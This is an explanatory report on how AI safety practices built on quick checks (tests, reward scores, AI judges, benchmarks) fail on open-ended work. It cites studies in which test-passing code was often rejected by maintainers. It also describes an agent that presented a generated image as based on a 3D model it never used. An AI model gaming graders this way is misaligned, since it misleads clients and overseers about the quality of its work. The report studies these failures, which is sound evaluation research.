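# AI safety practices built on measurable tasks, and how they hold up in open-ended work

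## What makes a task measurable, and which safety practices depend on it?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use a fairly small set of methods to find out whether a system works and is safe to release. They test it on problems with known answers, and during training they reward answers that pass a check. People or other AI models review its output, and a few users get a new version before everyone else. These methods work best when someone can quickly tell whether a result is right, as with a sum or a short computer program. Developers now also apply them to agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a file system or a browser. People give agents research, planning and advisory work, where results may take months to appear or experts may disagree about them.

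A measurable task is one whose success somebody can check soon, with little effort, and by a criterion that experts accept and that covers most of what matters. An open-ended task lacks such a check because its outcome comes late, is disputed, takes a lot of effort to assess, or is unsafe to observe. Whether a task is measurable has little to do with how hard it is to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei) gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size, which is hard, though a computer can check any proposed answer almost at once. A document on a company's culture is easy for almost anyone to write, but hardly anyone can tell whether it is good.

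### Four properties of a good check

Under the definition, a measurable task has a check that is fast, cheap, agreed and complete. Wei, an AI researcher, lists similar conditions that make it easy to train a model on a task: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank one solution above another. Ranking matters mainly in training, where it helps to know which of two failed attempts came closer. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Karpathy, another AI researcher, expects automation to advance fastest on verifiable tasks.

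Terminal Bench, a benchmark (a set of test tasks) that agents work on through a computer's command line, has a stricter standard. Its contributors reject any task that a program cannot mark reliably. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) offers a rule of thumb that a task description is clear enough if two experts could each write a checking program from it, and any solution that passed one program would pass the other.

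Each property can fail while the others hold. Speed is missing when someone proposes a new diet, which takes a minute to invent and, as Wei points out, years to check. Weighing the dieters is cheap and nobody disputes the scales, but the answer does not exist yet. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives an AI case: a model advises a scientist on the design of an experiment, and feedback on the advice has to wait until the scientist has run it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put delay into a formula for the cost of checking:

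cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome shows ÷ expert's experience

A compiler, the program that translates code for a computer to run, reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture investment takes years to show results, and the person who approved it is accountable throughout. The formula divides by experience because an experienced investor can partly foresee the outcome. It suits a firm deciding what to pay for, but it counts delay as a cost even though no payment makes the outcome arrive sooner.

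Checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it, even when the facts are available and undisputed. Software work that an expert has to grade by hand has the same problem. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of each grading at roughly 5% of the cost of doing the task. At that rate, grading one attempt at a 40-hour task takes two hours, and grading twenty attempts takes as long as doing the task. By contrast, Bercovich expects people who write a Terminal Bench task to re-run its checking program hundreds of times just to make sure that it never crashes.

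Bercovich gives "make this game more fun" as an example of a task to reject. Two friends can find out in an evening, at no expense, whether a game is fun, but they may disagree. AI safety experts also disagree about work in their own field. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals, then estimated how often a preference between two proposals matched the preferences of other researchers. Before any discussion the figure was 53%, barely above chance. It rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and only judgements held with strong confidence were kept. The final benchmark also left out close calls, keeping only pairs at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and agreement reached 77%. The best AI model tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. The 77% therefore describes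 agreement on clear cases, and is little guide to proposals on which researchers were unsure or nearly tied. Such disagreement also affects training. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a reward based on human preferences varies between raters for the same answer, and the variance of that noise is proportional to the disagreement.

Completeness is the easiest property to overlook, because an incomplete check still returns a clear answer. Wei's example is a website such as Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly see is working. A visitor can see that the pages load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or will survive ten times the traffic. According to a comment on *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that software maintainers would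 not have accepted many of the code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests.

### Late, disputed, expensive or dangerous

A task can also be hard to check because running the check could itself cause the harm, and this difficulty matters most for safety. A doctor who gives a patient an untried drug gets very direct evidence of its effects, but the patient may die if the drug fails. Testing the drug in a Petri dish endangers nobody but may not predict what it does in a body. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) uses this comparison to describe a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain.

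For AI that earns money, the trade-off between direct feedback and risk may be gradual. A developer could train a system to raise the value of a virtual trading wallet, then of a real one, then of a whole company. In Griffin's view, each step brings more direct feedback but also more financial and legal risk. Griffin suspects that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, has no such gradual path. The direct test would be to release a misaligned system more capable than any human, and nobody could count on correcting the mistake afterwards. By contrast, *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* observes that a company can find out how reliably a program transcribes speech before building it into a voice assistant.

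A fair objection to the phrase "hard to verify" is that it covers all of these cases, even though they have different remedies. When checking is expensive, a developer can pay once for an answer key or a broad set of software tests, then check every later attempt for almost nothing. *Benchmarking real work* proposes having the engineer who has just finished a job judge the agent's attempt at it, which makes grading cheaper because that engineer already knows what a good result looks like. When the evidence comes late, a developer can wait for it. A strategy memo that nobody can assess today becomes much easier to judge in six months, when its predictions have come true or failed. This helps only a developer that can wait that long, and one that replaces its models every few months may have retired the model by the time it gets the verdict.

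More money and time reduce disagreement only up to a point, as the discussions in TASTE showed. More money also improves an incomplete check, if somebody knows what the check leaves out. But more staff and time do not make it acceptable to run a dangerous test.

Some tasks may also look impossible to check only because current models do them so badly. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing a published AI safety experiment, and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged as right or wrong, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The paper argues that in 2023 a checking program would have had almost nothing to tell apart, so the task would have seemed beyond automated checking. The point is a good one, but the example is a favorable case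 because the experiment was already published, so a correct version existed and somebody could write the 14 requirements, whereas nobody has such a list for a new research idea.

Real tasks often combine several of these difficulties. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the worst cases as tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't help check the work, the concepts may be confused, and checking may be hardly easier than doing the task.

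### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) instead consider whether human judgement can replace a missing test. They place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

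Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nearly everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though hardly anyone could define exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues count writing among these easy tasks. They think models write well because developers can train them on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they rate highly. They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically flawed, meaning that people's errors share a direction and so do not cancel out.

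Human feedback can work when individual raters are unreliable, but it fails when a shared misconception makes them wrong more often than right. Suppose 101 people independently judge which of two answers is better, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception cut each person's chance to 40%, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and adding raters would lower that further. Training on those ratings teaches the model to produce what the raters wrongly approve of, and the errors that remain in its work are the ones they tend to miss.

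Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves and that physicists widely accepted in the nineteenth century. Polling more physicists in 1880 would presumably have produced the same wrong answer with more confidence. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity overturned the idea. Science usually recovers from bad collective judgement by trying things and seeing them fail, but in alignment this is too dangerous.

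Whether a task belongs in this category depends on who is judging. Some tasks that are too hard for a layperson are easy for a specialist, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest using them as practice cases, with the specialist's verdict treated as the truth. But a researcher needs the right answers to show that people are systematically wrong about a task, and tasks in this category lack them. A developer will therefore often be unsure whether its raters are only making random errors or are all making the same mistake.

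### Proxies and Goodhart's law

When people cannot measure what they care about, they measure a proxy, something that usually goes along with it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that such regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a developer scores a model's answers from 0 to 10. For 99 answers in 100, the score equals the true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 9. The remaining one is worthless padding that scores 10. An answer picked at random has an average quality of about 4.5. If the developer generates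 ten answers and keeps the top scorer, average quality rises to 7.4. With a hundred answers, the average winning score rises to 9.6 but average quality drops to 3.3, because a hundred answers usually include a padded one, which gets the top score. Length can mislead real scoring models in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better. Not every proxy fails this badly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the result depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, and that optimizing the measure can be merely useless or actively harmful.

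### The practices and what they assume

Each practice in the table below uses a quick measurement as a proxy for a result that people care about. Much of the experience with these practices comes from tasks that suit them. *Benchmarking real work* argues, for example, that benchmarks of long software jobs rarely include fuzzy tasks because they are hard to grade, so the scores may overstate what models can do in ordinary work.

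| Practice | What developers do | What it assumes about measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading | Run a program, such as a set of software tests, that marks work as passed or failed | The program's criterion covers most of what makes the work good |
| Reward-based training | Score a model's answers and adjust the model towards those that score well, sometimes using a rubric, a weighted list of criteria | A high score means good work, even after long training to raise it |
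| Short behaviour tests | Put a model in brief staged situations and record how it acts | Conduct over a few exchanges predicts conduct over a long job |
| Agents' own reports | Read an agent's summary in place of the full record of its actions | The summary matches the record, or a reader can cheaply find out that it does not |
| Review | Have a person or a second model look for mistakes | A reviewer can recognise a mistake, and with less effort than doing the work again |
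| Trial releases | Give some users the new version and compare their responses with those of other users | Harm appears during the trial, in something the company records |
| Scored safety research | Have researchers or agents improve a number that represents safety | The number improves only when the model becomes safer |
| Risk thresholds | Fix a level of dangerous ability in advance and add safeguards when a model reaches it | Tests can still tell a model below the level from one above it |
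| Targets inside organisations | Set goals for teams and reward staff who meet them | What a team can count follows what the organisation wants |

These practices also depend on one another. A company that sets a risk threshold uses tests to determine whether a model exceeds it, and an automated grader often scores those tests. An incomplete grading criterion can therefore affect the decision to release the model, and several reassuring results may share the same flaw.

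## Is AI mostly deployed on tasks that are easy to check?

Many safety practices depend on quick checks, but companies also use AI for a lot of work that is hard to check. Software engineering, which includes many measurable tasks, makes up about half of what agents do on one large platform, though a good deal of it can't be checked quickly. Many companies also run agents in other fields with no clear measure of success.

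### What agents do on one company's platform

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to its Claude models. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program, editing a file or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce followed, each with no more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

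Claude assigned these labels after reading each call together with the instructions and conversation around it. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data by hand, so they validated the labels on internal data where they could. They found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved, so their figure of 73% of calls with some human involvement is an upper limit. They also could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test, such as an order to trade cryptocurrency.

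Counting tool calls also inflates software's share, as Anthropic acknowledges. If a coding agent makes 200 calls to fix one bug while a customer service agent answers 50 questions with four calls each, software accounts for half of the calls but only one of the 51 jobs. The March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's regular report on what people use Claude for, describes a similar effect (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, splits work into many small requests, and the index labels each one as a separate task.

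The figure for irreversible actions, by contrast, may make risky jobs look rarer than they are. An agent might read 49 files and then send a customer the wrong price, so only one of its 50 actions would be irreversible. If every job took 50 actions and none included more than one irreversible action, then 0.8% of actions being irreversible would mean that 40% of jobs included one. Anthropic could not link separate API calls into whole jobs, so the true share of jobs is unknown. Its data also covers only its own customers, and agents built on other companies' models may do a different mix of work.

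Software makes up a much smaller share of finished outputs. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in its chat app and in Cowork, its agent for general office work, by what Claude produced. Code and technical work made up about a sixth, written deliverables such as documents and presentations about a third, and explanations, guidance and other conversational answers about another third. These figures exclude Claude Code, and therefore much of the programming, but they still show that people often ask Claude for things that no program can mark as right or wrong.

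Later studies measure different things, but they also describe agents working outside programming. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as agents spread through its offices. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. People there said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. Such benefits would be hard to trace to a single task that somebody could grade.

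### Deployments with no clean metric

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems already serving users, in full production or in a pilot. They recruited mostly through AI events and professional networks. Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on few answers.

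Of the 69 systems whose builders named a field, 48% were in technology, 44% in finance and banking, and 42% in corporate services, with some systems in more than one field. Software is much less dominant here than in Anthropic's data, partly because each system is counted once, however many actions it takes.

Most of these agents worked in short runs. Of the 60 systems for which the survey had an answer, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% fewer than five. People also did much of the checking. Only 31 respondents answered the question about checking methods, and about 23 of them (74%) used human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users judge whether the output is correct. About half used a second AI model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues write that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. That is a little too strong,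 because the sample was small and respondents could choose several methods, so the result doesn't show that they relied on human evaluation most.

Many of the agents did work that has no quick test, which complicates the premise that AI is mostly deployed on tasks that are easy to check. Among the interviewed teams, those with coding agents were unusual because they could check the work quickly with compilers and software tests. Another team, whose agent helped clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, learned of mistakes only when they led to financial losses or kept patients waiting for approval. That task is open-ended by the definition used here, yet the agent was in use. It followed a fixed sequence of looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment was medically necessary and identifying risks, and a nurse made the final decision.

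Such teams can usually measure time. Among respondents with deployed systems, 80% said they had built an agent to raise productivity and 72% to reduce hours of human work, but only 12% to reduce risk. The interviewed teams commonly compared how long a job took with and without the agent. Time is quick and easy to measure and hardly anyone disputes it, but it doesn't show whether the insurance request was correct. Pan and colleagues suggest that teams may favor productivity uses because the benefit is easy to count. If so, measurability does influence what companies deploy, but they can measure the time saved and not the quality of the work.

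### How teams judge an agent without a benchmark

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark. Regulated fields had little public data to build one from, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A team that made voice agents gave each client different tools and local dialogue, so no single test would have suited them all. Even comparing an agent with what it replaced could be difficult, because one human resources agent, for example, replaced a mix of staff procedures and older software that nobody had measured as a whole.

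Teams without a benchmark relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system, and A/B tests. The five teams that made their own benchmarks mostly started from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Teams in different fields arrived at much the same routine. They wrote a first set of questions with trusted answers, collected questions from users, and had experts review those exchanges and add to the set. Over time the set comes to resemble the agent's real work, but it also includes any wrong answers that the experts mistook for correct ones.

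Two teams also checked answers while the agent was in use. A judge model gave each answer a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, the experts would miss wrong answers that scored high. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 high-scoring answers a day, 2% of them are wrong, and experts read one in twenty. The experts will read about one wrong answer a day, and they may not recognise that it is wrong.

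Some teams focused more on limiting the damage from wrong answers. One agent that investigated faults in a live computer system could write bug reports but not change the system, and engineers decided how to respond. Other teams released their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and someone familiar with the work was nearby.

### Why software leads

Ease of checking is only one possible explanation for software's large share of AI deployment. Anthropic points out that anyone can run code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. But programmers were also the first to build and use agents, they can usually undo a bad change to their code, and AI developers have had a lot of public code to train models on.

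Comparing tasks within one group of programmers helps to separate these explanations. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. All were early adopters with the same tools, so a head start cannot explain why they delegated some tasks and kept others. They tended to delegate work that was easy to verify, low-stakes or boring, and they kept most design decisions. One praised Claude for any task where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". This is the most direct evidence that ease of checking matters, although it is self-reported by employees of an AI company. Design and planning also rose from 1% to 10% of the company's internal Claude Code use in six months, even though design presumably did not become easier to check.

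Low stakes, which the engineers also mentioned, are hard to separate from ease of checking. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but only after somebody notices that today's is wrong, so being able to undo a mistake is most useful where tests reveal it quickly. Only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent explore freely without a planned workflow. That agent worked in a sandbox, an environment cut off from live systems, and its changes had to pass rigorous automated checks. Teams in other fields got some of the same protection by giving agents read-only access. Reversibility therefore depends partly on what a company builds and is not a fixed advantage of software. Anthropic's 0.8% figure covers all fields together, so it does not help here.

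Software did get a head start in AI use. Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage but only 4% of employment in the United States, according to Anthropic's June index. If the head start were the whole explanation, software's share should shrink as other professions catch up. Anthropic reports in the index that newer users do bring Claude lower-paid kinds of work than the very technical early adopters did. But in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic also notes that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Since both kinds of use are growing, it is too early to tell whether the head start fully explains software's share.

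None of these studies measures the effect of training data, which overlaps with ease of checking. Users can run tests to see whether a program works, and developers can use the same tests to decide which of a model's attempts to reward. Research in other sciences leaves the same ambiguity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, against an estimated 27.6% of their working time. Surveyed scientists considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results. Researchers may favor Claude for analysis because they can check it, or because analysis involves a lot of code and models are good at code. Analysis isn't always easy to check, though, since it can run without errors and still compare the wrong groups.

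How closely people supervise an agent also depends on the product they use. Among the blog posts and articles Anthropic looked at, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. The requests were similar, and a blog post is equally hard to check in either product, so some people evidently delegate whole pieces of work that have no test.

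### Short runs and scarce attention

Agents have begun to work for longer without a person since Pan and colleagues collected their data in 2025. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code runs nearly doubled in length, to over 45 minutes. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. Relying on a person to check agents' work is less effective when that person has time to read only part of it.

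The evidence does not support the claim that companies mostly deploy AI on tasks that are easy to check. It better supports the narrower claim that companies tend to leave agents alone for longer where a program can test the work and people can undo mistakes, and that elsewhere they have mostly relied on short runs and supervision by someone who knows the job.

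## Does passing an automated test mean the work is good?

Companies let coding agents work unsupervised for longer partly because software tests can catch the agents' mistakes. The tests give more protection when they check more of what makes work good. METR has measured this for code by asking the people who maintain software projects whether they would accept work that had passed the tests.

### How an automated grader marks code

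SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 tasks from open-source software projects. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request, called an issue, that a programmer has already resolved. The agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. The grader then runs tests that came with the programmer's fix, and the task counts as solved if the patch passes them.

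Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, one task in METR's *Research Update* was to write a function that extracts a section of text without splitting an emoji. One of its 26 tests calls the function to get the second symbol from a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand, and passes only if the function returns the pizza. Such tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and they don't check the documentation or how easily another programmer could maintain the code.

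In that study, from August 2025, METR gave 18 tasks from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none usable as written. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not correctly implement the task. The researchers estimated that fixing a patch that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for such tasks. Four patches is a very small sample, though, and the researchers did not review human code in the same way for comparison.

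### What maintainers thought of code that passed

In March 2026 METR published a larger study that relied on maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's issues. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

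Maintainers sometimes turn down good work too, so the researchers mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average they placed the human patches 90% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that many of these rejections came down to a last detail or to taste. METR therefore reported each model's acceptance rate as a share of the human one:

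adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate ÷ 68%

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. The main analysis assumed that maintainers would have rejected any patch that failed the tests. A small check supported this assumption. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of them.

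Averaged over the five models, the automated score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Objections to finishing details do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers counted every patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the models still scored only about half as well as on the tests.

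The adjustment is rough. Dividing by 68% corrects for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad ones they accept. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the human rate and made the models look worse by comparison. On the other hand, the researchers told maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault the researchers had found in 14 of the 15 patches they reviewed in 2025.

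Maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, problems that take a programmer time but are usually easy to fix. They rejected others mainly because they broke code elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the reported problem despite passing its tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for failing at the core of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

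The gap may also be widening, but the evidence is weak. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the gap was shrinking. The gap itself is much better established. It appears in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

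METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so the result does not justify subtracting 24 points from a current model's score. The study is better evidence about the tests than about what models can do. People had screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that reject valid fixes, but such screening does not catch tests that are too lenient.

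### Judging whole projects by hand

People can assess qualities that no test covers, and some newer benchmarks rely on them. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 freelance projects, mostly from workers on the platform Upwork. They include 3D product models, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analyses. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered. They choose one of three ratings:

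1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

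Evaluators reportedly agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because at launch nearly all of the agents' work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject almost everything. High agreement would be stronger evidence now that agents succeed more often.

The best agent at launch, in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, set by Anthropic's Fable 5 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). That figure was based on 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If the model had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives Fable 5's rate as 15.8%. The current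 record is 41.3%, held by Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that score, along with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of this rise came from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that agents in the original evaluations had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out. The score of 2.5% therefore probably understated what the models of 2025 could do, even if the human evaluators judged every file correctly.

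### Realistic tasks with tidy instructions

In their review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham compare the Remote Labor Index with two other benchmarks of paid work. OpenAI built GDPval from tasks in 44 occupations, chosen from the industries that contribute most to the American economy. The company Mercor built APEX-Agents from tasks in three highly paid professions.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
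|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly visual and audio projects | Mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Source of tasks | Projects that freelancers had completed | Experts devised them | Experts devised them and made them hard for models |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the work with a professional's | Experts compare the work with a professional's | An AI model checks it against a rubric |
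| Top score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

All three benchmarks are presented as measures of economically valuable work, yet their top scores in the same month ranged from 4% to 74%. The scores depend heavily on which tasks are chosen, so it would be a mistake to read any of them as the share of real work that AI can do.

Brand and Burnham argue that the three benchmarks are also limited because their tasks are well defined and self-contained. The agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and delivers once. It can't ask the client what they meant or show them a draft, and it doesn't have to consider a company's wider policies and plans. APEX-Agents is somewhat messier, because agents have to find the relevant documents among duplicates and files from unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such benchmarks to mean that professionals hand over more tasks and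 spend more of their time planning and checking, but not that AI can do whole jobs.

The choice of projects for the Remote Labor Index supports this. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires interacting with other people and work that nobody can evaluate immediately, such as improving a website's search ranking. The remaining projects are open-ended in that they are expensive to grade and partly a matter of taste, but evaluators don't have to wait for the outcome, because they can open the files the same day.

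Benchmarks also leave out most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* covers 29 benchmarks and finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have even one task with at least five test questions.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee. The tasks are few and come from one organisation, but the results suggest that current models can earn most of the marks for a piece of work and still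 fall short of what an employer would accept.

### How a grader's blind spots reach a release decision

A company that bases a release on test scores accepts whatever faults the tests miss. Suppose it lets an agent change live software without human review once the agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks. The agent passes on 80 of 100, but ten of the 80 passing patches break something that the tests never run. The score doesn't reflect these failures, so the managers who approve the release have no reason to look for them. A larger benchmark of 500 tasks would reduce the chance variation in an 80% score to about two points, but the tests would still miss this kind of breakage.

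Whether a mistaken score is dangerous depends on the decision it informs. An inflated score for useful work can lead a company to trust an agent too early. In a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, an inflated score leads to more caution than necessary, and the dangerous mistake is a score that is too low. That could happen if the grader rejects an unusual but working attack, or if the test has a time limit like the one-hour limit in the first Remote Labor Index evaluations.

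Developers have good reason to want automated graders for open-ended work as well. If the 5% grading cost that *Benchmarking real work* gives for software also held for freelance projects, grading one model on the whole Remote Labor Index would take about 350 hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an AI judge that opens the agent's work and the professional's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers tuned it on four earlier models until it passed about 3% of their work, close to the human figure of 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

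| Model | Rate according to people | Rate according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what an automated judge can miss. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's errors to today's agents still being weak at operating such 3D software. The judge had agreed well with human evaluators on older models, whose failures were probably more obvious. A correction that a developer works out on one generation of models may therefore fail on the next, which is the one the developer has to make decisions about.

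### When a wrong level does no harm

The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. That may be enough for a developer that wants to know whether its new model is better than its last one, since a grader that adds 20 points to every score still picks the best candidate. The Center for AI Safety therefore considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress, but not for measuring how much work a model can do.

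A correlation like this can come mostly from large differences between old and new models, and it is little help in ranking models that perform similarly. The judge scored GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 within a point of each other. The human evaluators had accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's projects and 20 of Opus 4.8's, so even the human ranking depends on a difference of five projects.

Rankings also fail when the candidates differ in something that the grader ignores. In the March 2026 study, METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5 came second of the five models on the automated tests, with 39 minutes to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still led when maintainers judged the work, with 8 minutes, but GPT-5 fell to 2, below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 6. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's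 tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Still, GPT-5's drop fits the maintainers' complaints about the quality of its code, which the tests did not measure. Goodhart's law suggests that such reversals will become more common if developers train models on the score itself.

Even a perfect ranking of agents is not enough when a decision depends on how good their work is in absolute terms. The best of five agents may still break live software too often to work without review. A company that requires a fixed score for release, or is deciding how many reviewers it can do without, needs to know what share of the work is acceptable. Evidence from code and freelance projects suggests that automated scores can overstate that share by a factor of two or three.

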